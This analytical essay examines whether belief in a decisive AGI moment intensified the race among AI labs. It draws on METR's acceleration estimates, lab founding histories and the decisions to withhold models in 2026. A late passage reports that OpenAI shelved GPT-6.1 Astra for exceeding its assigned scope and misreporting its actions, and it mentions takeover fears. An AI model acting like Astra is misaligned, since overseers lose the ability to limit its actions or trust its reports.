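In these figures, the lead has not widened steadily since 2024. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, while the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A proprietary model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A lead of about three months over a Chinese company is far shorter than the one to three years Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive.

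However, the gap depends on the skill. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model scored about as well on hacking and other cybersecurity tasks as the best proprietary models had six to seven months earlier. The cybersecurity gap matters more than the gap in average scores if a decisive advantage would come from disabling other countries' computers.

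All these comparisons use published models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The real gap between two labs could be larger or smaller than the gap between their releases, depending on how long each waits before releasing its models.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The evidence that AI is accelerating AI research is recent. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that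 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, was that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this difference might arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

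Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which AI does not directly speed up, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to make up the difference. In Anthropic's example, doubling the speed produces an 81-fold yearly gain. Computing power would still contribute its usual factor of 3, so algorithms would have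 to contribute a factor of 27, which is three years of normal improvement in one.

Better algorithms require both research labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the rate of progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes about nine times the labor. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra put the necessary increase at roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's employees informally estimated that internal models made them about twelve times as productive. If more capable models keep raising that figure, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

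This is a large change from what Katja Grace described in 2014, when improving Google's search engine would hardly have sped up Google's own work. Yet it doesn't prove that a runaway process has begun. If progress doubled in speed and stayed at that speed, it would still be steady. A runaway process requires the speedup to keep growing despite limited computing power and harder problems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is a reason for concern, but a bottleneck may not be visible until a company reaches it.

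METR's report changed some forecasts sharply. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75 percent. In August the group reported only slightly shorter timelines. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November.

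All of the update's forecasters now expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations mostly put the AI researcher's arrival between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, while their full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. Their most important source was METR's report, so these forecasts do not independently confirm it, and they are probably too early if METR overestimated the effect.

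### Why a short lead may grow

No lead looks decisive so far. The two best companies were tied in October, a third was close behind, and anyone could download a model about three months behind the best. This fits Katzke and Futerman's view that gradual progress rarely lets one competitor pull away, because others copy or steal its methods, or intervene once they see who is winning.

The same lead in months is worth more when capability doubles faster. The gap in what labs' systems can do could therefore grow even if the gap between their release dates stays the same.

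The lead will grow if AI speeds up one lab's research more than another's. For example, if the leading lab doubles its pace while its rival continues at the old pace, a three-month lead becomes fifteen months of normal progress after a year. If both labs double their pace, the leader is still only three calendar months ahead. OpenAI's tie with Anthropic in October suggests that Anthropic had not pulled away, at least with the models it had released.

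Theft could also close a gap quickly. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies soon train an AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. A thief would still need enough computing power to run many copies of the model and carry out its experiments.

A decisive lead would show up late in the public scores. If a lab's best model greatly sped up its research, the lab would have good reason to use the model internally for months before selling it. Meanwhile, its rivals would be comparing themselves with an older model.

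## Did the belief make risky racing more or less likely?

In the race models, expecting a decisive moment can make a lab either more reckless or more careful, and we can't tell from a formula which effect was stronger in practice. A better method is to ask, for particular decisions, what the same people would probably have done if they had thought of AI as an important but ordinary technology.

The answer can differ for the number of labs, how soon AGI arrives and how careful each lab is. A belief could lead people to found several extra labs and bring AGI forward by years, but also make each lab more careful than an ordinary company.

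### The warning that attracted competitors

On February 3, 2023, Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

What Altman wrote about DeepMind is largely true, though he had a motive to exaggerate because Yudkowsky had recently blamed him and his peers for endangering humanity. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first large backer. To fund the company, Thiel had to believe that AGI was possible, but he didn't have to believe that its arrival would be dangerous or have a single winner. If nobody had believed in a decisive moment, Hassabis might still have won Thiel over, though meeting him would have been harder.

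The belief mattered more to OpenAI. If Altman had seen AGI as an ordinary product in 2015, a nonprofit with nothing to sell would have been an odd response to Google's lead. Former OpenAI staff later co-founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI's largest early donor started xAI. Without the belief, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu would still have done AI research, but these four independent labs probably would not exist in anything like their present form.

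Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, thinks its founding also ruined a safer plan. According to his account, reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, Hassabis meant to reach AGI first with Google's resources and then use his lead to work on safety. He says Musk, Altman and Sutskever did not trust Hassabis with that much power, so they started a rival and "torpedoed" the plan.

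Kokotajlo was interpreting the emails from Musk's lawsuit and had not seen the events himself, but his account fits the emails well. It probably overstates how secure DeepMind's lead was, because several large companies had been bidding for the best researchers since 2012. Belief in a single decisive moment might persuade people to join Hassabis, but it also gave anyone who distrusted him a strong reason to compete.

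### Distrust without a plan

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how distrust could spread in *Pivotal Act Intentions*. He imagined a lab that plans to use the first safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by hacking, destroying hardware, running media campaigns or making threats. The lab would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and other institutions would become reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its staff would start to distrust new colleagues who doubted the plan. If the lab built something powerful, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. And because people change jobs, competitors would hear about the plan, fear for their own safety and take more risks to avoid losing.

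Critch also found a gap in the reasoning behind such a plan. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction, and that somebody would eventually build an unsafe one if the world let every project continue. But he didn't think this meant the first lab had to stop the others by itself. Before it has AGI, the lab will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to neutral outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone. Critch thought humanity should have tools for disabling dangerous hardware in an emergency, but that AGI labs shouldn't be the ones to build those tools.

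One commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions* thought acting alone was still far easier than the alternatives. Another asked what the lab would do after melting the world's AI chips, when every government would see it as an enemy.

Critch wrote in 2022 that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy, so it is unlikely to have caused their race directly. However, suspicion is enough to produce much of the distrust he described. Musk thought Hassabis wanted one mind to rule the world, and Sutskever and Brockman later worried that Musk's terms would let him become a dictator. They could have these fears without evidence that anyone planned a pivotal act, as long as they believed that whoever controlled the first AGI could carry one out.

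Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) about the dangers of both an actual AI race and talk of one. They thought such talk could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or increase the risk of conflict, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They also acknowledged that some of the competition was real, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious national goals. Altman's unsupported 2017 claim about a secret Chinese AGI project is the sort of talk they had in mind. It probably did little harm, because American intelligence agencies checked it. If officials had believed him without checking, the United States might have started a crash program to compete with an imaginary Chinese project.

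### Stuart Russell's testimony

In May 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of the danger of a winner-take-all race while testifying as an expert for Musk in his case against OpenAI. "Whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage," he said, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He expected that advantage to keep growing, and said the struggle to win it was itself a threat to humanity.

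Musk's lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour, but he had been asking for tighter oversight of AI labs for years. His testimony was limited more by his role, which was to explain the pressures on the whole field. eWEEK's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) points out that he did not review OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assess its internal safety policies. He therefore gave a good reason why a lab might cut corners, but no evidence that OpenAI had done so.

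According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said in pretrial testimony in December 2025 that Hassabis had told him of very similar concerns, "that they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of". This is Russell's report of a private conversation, but it fits what Hassabis has said publicly about competition.

Russell also compared the risk lab leaders accept with the risk he thought the public would accept. He mentioned an estimate of a 25 percent chance of extinction and said figures from leading experts, including Amodei and Hassabis, were in the same range. He thought people would consider a risk of about 1 in 100 million per year reasonable. A 25 percent risk spread evenly over 25 years would be about 1 percent a year, or a million times the level he thought people would consider reasonable.

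If lab leaders really hold such estimates and keep building, fear of catastrophe can't be enough to stop them. Each can think the race is a mistake and also that quitting alone would achieve nothing. eWEEK describes a 2025 model from the research organization RAND with the same result, in which competitors keep accelerating until they have a way to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the danger.

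### Scaling up to gain time

The belief could also make a lab move faster for the sake of safety. After GPT-2, people at OpenAI worried that larger language models would worsen the dangers they had warned about. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei responded by arguing that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. He thought a longer lead would leave more time to make the model safe before somebody less careful caught up.

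Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the most powerful processors then available. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen a large number. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable.

Amodei was trying to give OpenAI a long enough lead to do its safety work, but the attempt also alerted its rivals. Hao writes that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and that researchers at Google and Meta asked their leaders to do the same, mostly without success. Amodei also didn't control how long the model stayed private. OpenAI gave outside developers access in June 2020, and he left the company at the end of the year.

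OpenAI would probably have built a larger model even without his argument. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project possible. The belief seems to have given them a respectable reason to take one enormous step instead of several smaller ones. This is the clearest case in the labs' history of concern about safety making AI arrive sooner.

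### Claude, ChatGPT and a false rumor

In the summer of 2022, Amodei's own company, Anthropic, had about 50 employees and a chatbot, Claude, that was far more powerful than anything he had seen. He decided not to release it because he wanted to avoid setting off a race, Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said in 2024. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

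Part of Anthropic's account supports this explanation. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that the company used the first Claude for safety research and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. An ordinary company would want to launch its product while it was well ahead of everything else on the market.

Anthropic published this in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made the decision look like a principled sacrifice. In 2022 the sacrifice was much less obvious. Meta had released a chatbot a few months before ChatGPT, and it flopped, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Anthropic was also a very small company. Still, fear of a race was probably the main reason for the decision, and that fear didn't depend on expecting one winner. Anthropic called the arrival of powerful AI a potentially "pivotal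 moment", but it was thinking of a transition over years or decades, and it worried that competition would lead companies or countries to deploy systems nobody could trust.

According to NDTV, Amodei estimated in 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months" from the decision, and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. His estimate is reasonable if the alternative was to release Claude that summer. But OpenAI also hurried because Claude existed.

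OpenAI had been working on a chat assistant and had considered launching it with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard about Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose investigation Inside Retail republished. One of them recalled the feeling that "we got to ship this in two weeks". Mallaby's biography of Hassabis adds that the rumor Altman heard was false. The two accounts are consistent if Anthropic had a chatbot but was not about to release it.

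OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, about three months after Anthropic decided to wait and three and a half months before GPT-4 came out. Keeping Claude private therefore delayed the race by perhaps three months compared with releasing it that summer. But building Claude at all may have brought the race forward by about as much, because the false rumor pushed OpenAI to hurry, as false reports of Soviet missiles had pushed the United States in the 1950s. These estimates assume that Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT and that nobody else would have launched a successful chatbot in the meantime. Even so, they show that a lab gains little by withholding a model when its rivals know the model exists but can't find out what the lab plans to do with it.

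Nothing suggests that Altman hurried because he thought AGI was at stake. Brockman later said of ChatGPT that "none of us were that enamored by it," and Altman's announcement called it "an early demo of what's possible", as Willison (2025) recalls. On October 1, Altman had emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a small language model soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. Someone who feared a crowded race to AGI might want that, but so would anyone running a company that was ahead. The part of the email that Willison (2026) quotes from the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit contains no safety argument.

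The launch that did most to start the commercial race was therefore an ordinary attempt to beat a competitor. The belief contributed indirectly. It had helped create OpenAI, and then a quarrel about safety and trust helped create the rival Altman wanted to beat.

### Hassabis at war

Five months after ChatGPT's launch, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Google had already released its chatbot, Bard, that March. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said in the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* that the push to stay dominant had become "a race to the bottom". She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved.

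Google would almost certainly have responded in much the same way if nobody there had heard of the idea of a decisive moment. People might soon ask a chatbot the questions they had been typing into Google's search engine, which paid for nearly everything else the company did. Hassabis's beliefs gave him a reason to regret the race and to want a slower one, but they did not noticeably slow Google down. If anything, someone who thinks the winner will shape the future has another reason to compete when a rival pulls ahead.

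Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Before then, companies with strong models had been fairly cautious about releasing them. Only Anthropic's caution clearly came from fear of a race. Google also had a profitable business and a reputation to protect, and either would have been reason enough to keep an unreliable chatbot private.

### The models withheld in 2026

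Labs have since held back models they knew customers would pay for. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, in a program called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the industry time to prepare. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, the first time it had published such an account without putting the model on sale.

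This is close to what Critch recommended in 2022, because a lab found a surprising capability well before AGI and showed it to outsiders, who could use it to protect themselves. But the decision makes sense without any theory of AGI. Security researchers have long told software makers about flaws before publishing them. Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to harm Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were among the partners. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, judged the restriction necessary on the security evidence alone.

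A company that did not believe in catastrophic risk might have found the danger later, because it had less reason to look, but it would probably still have restricted the model once it knew. The restriction had little effect on the race to build stronger systems, since Anthropic could keep using Mythos internally. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

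OpenAI's decision that September was more unusual because the problem was the model's own behavior. The company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, of whether it stayed within the scope it was given and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

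In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit and noted that it had also recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. But he found it worrying that a private company could make such a decision by itself.

Systems that exceed their instructions and hide it worry people who fear an AI takeover, but they also worry anyone who might give a coding agent access to a company's files. OpenAI therefore had a good commercial reason to shelve Astra, and it gave up little by doing so, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The belief probably made its main contribution years earlier, when researchers who feared a catastrophe did much of the early work on testing AI systems for deception, long before customers were asking for it. Once a lab has such tests, its managers can act on a bad result as they would on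 any other defect, whatever they think about takeoff.

### Would there have been a race anyway?

Mallaby leans toward the view that the race was inevitable, and there are good arguments for it. Once Google had published the design of the transformer, anyone with enough computers could discover that larger models worked better and see a large market for them. Even OpenAI needed a practical demonstration to raise large sums. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft before its first investment in OpenAI, in 2019. OpenAI's video game program and robotic hand hadn't impressed him. He wanted an assistant that could digest books and answer questions, and an improved GPT-2 persuaded him to let the deal go ahead.

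Personal rivalry can also make AI companies race, even without any theory about AGI. Inside Retail describes how OpenAI and Anthropic raced to sell shares to the public in 2026. Altman pressed his chief financial officer over a timetable she doubted the company could meet, and when Anthropic filed confidentially on June 1, OpenAI followed a week later. The two companies hurried for prestige and investors' money, though no one thinks the second company to list its shares will lose control of the future.

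A reviewer who otherwise admired Mallaby's biography was not convinced that the race had to happen. Mallaby writes that competition with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition among American companies, though he may only have been reporting Hassabis's view. The reviewer replied that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have signed nuclear weapons treaties. He also thought that Altman and Musk had started the race for reasons unrelated to China, and that people now used China to justify a competition they wanted for less noble reasons.

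The order of events supports his account of how the race began. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google in 2015, two years before they started discussing China. According to Hao, Chinese companies became enthusiastic about funding very large language models only after ChatGPT showed they might earn the money back. A Chinese researcher told her that no team there, however good, would have received $1 billion for such an expensive technology without clearly explaining what it would be and what it was for.

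China better explains why the race is hard to stop now. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, another review of the biography, says DeepSeek's arrival in 2025 showed that the race had become multipolar "and therefore essentially ungovernable". That inference is too strong, since countries do sometimes govern things together. But an agreement among a few American companies would no longer cover everyone who matters.

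Hao goes further than the reviewer. She concluded that even Google and DeepMind did not commit unlimited money to scaling until after ChatGPT, and that doing so first took OpenAI's unusual combination of billionaire backers, ideology and fundraising. She is a strong critic of OpenAI, and it is easier to conclude in hindsight that nobody else was about to do the same. Google's researchers had been asking for a giant model since 2020, Meta had already tried a chatbot, and Anthropic had a good one. Somebody would probably have launched a popular chatbot within a year or so of late 2022, whatever OpenAI did.

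Her argument is much stronger about the years before that. From 2015 to 2019, OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars on research that earned almost nothing, and Musk gave most of the money because he was afraid of DeepMind. Without people who expected AGI to settle the future, companies would still have discovered the value of larger models, but they would have had less reason to invest so much in them so early. A race among large technology companies was very likely at some point, but the one that began in 2022 came sooner, perhaps by a few years, and included more independent labs than it otherwise would have.

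### More labs and more safety work

An earlier race among more labs could still be safer if each lab is careful enough. In the example above, three labs with a 10 percent risk each produced an overall risk of 27 percent. If the belief doubled the number of labs to six, each would need a risk of about 5 percent to keep the overall risk the same, and would have less time for the research needed to achieve that.

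The belief has led labs to take some precautions that an ordinary software company would not. They employ researchers to look for dangers that no customer has complained about, and several have published policies on when they would hold back a model. Perrigo reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released such policies after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. But in the same article, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned that such voluntary promises "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Less than two years later, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, partly because of competition, as Semafor reported.

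None of the decisions to hold back a model delayed a comparable release by more than several months. Founding OpenAI and scaling up GPT-3 probably sped the field up by more than that, so the belief has so far sped AI up more than it has slowed it down. Its effect on how careful the labs are is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how careful they would have been without it, or whether a safety test has prevented a catastrophe.

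In November 2026 many prominent people concluded that Anthropic, the most safety-conscious of the leading labs, was adding to the danger. They signed a statement, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the organizers also cited Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

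The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to take the same alternative course. The number of signers also doesn't show what would have happened without the company. But the accusation is largely accurate, since Anthropic says that self-improving AI is dangerous while trying to stay at the front of the field that is building it. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the six-week delay in training, but the timing alone doesn't show that the statement led to the delay.

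Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he wanted to change the industry so that companies would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards whoever takes the risk. If Anthropic had achieved this, its rivals would hold back dangerous models even when that cost them a lot. OpenAI's decision about Astra is the nearest example so far, but OpenAI had its own reasons not to sell a model that misreported its work, and it had a replacement ready within weeks.
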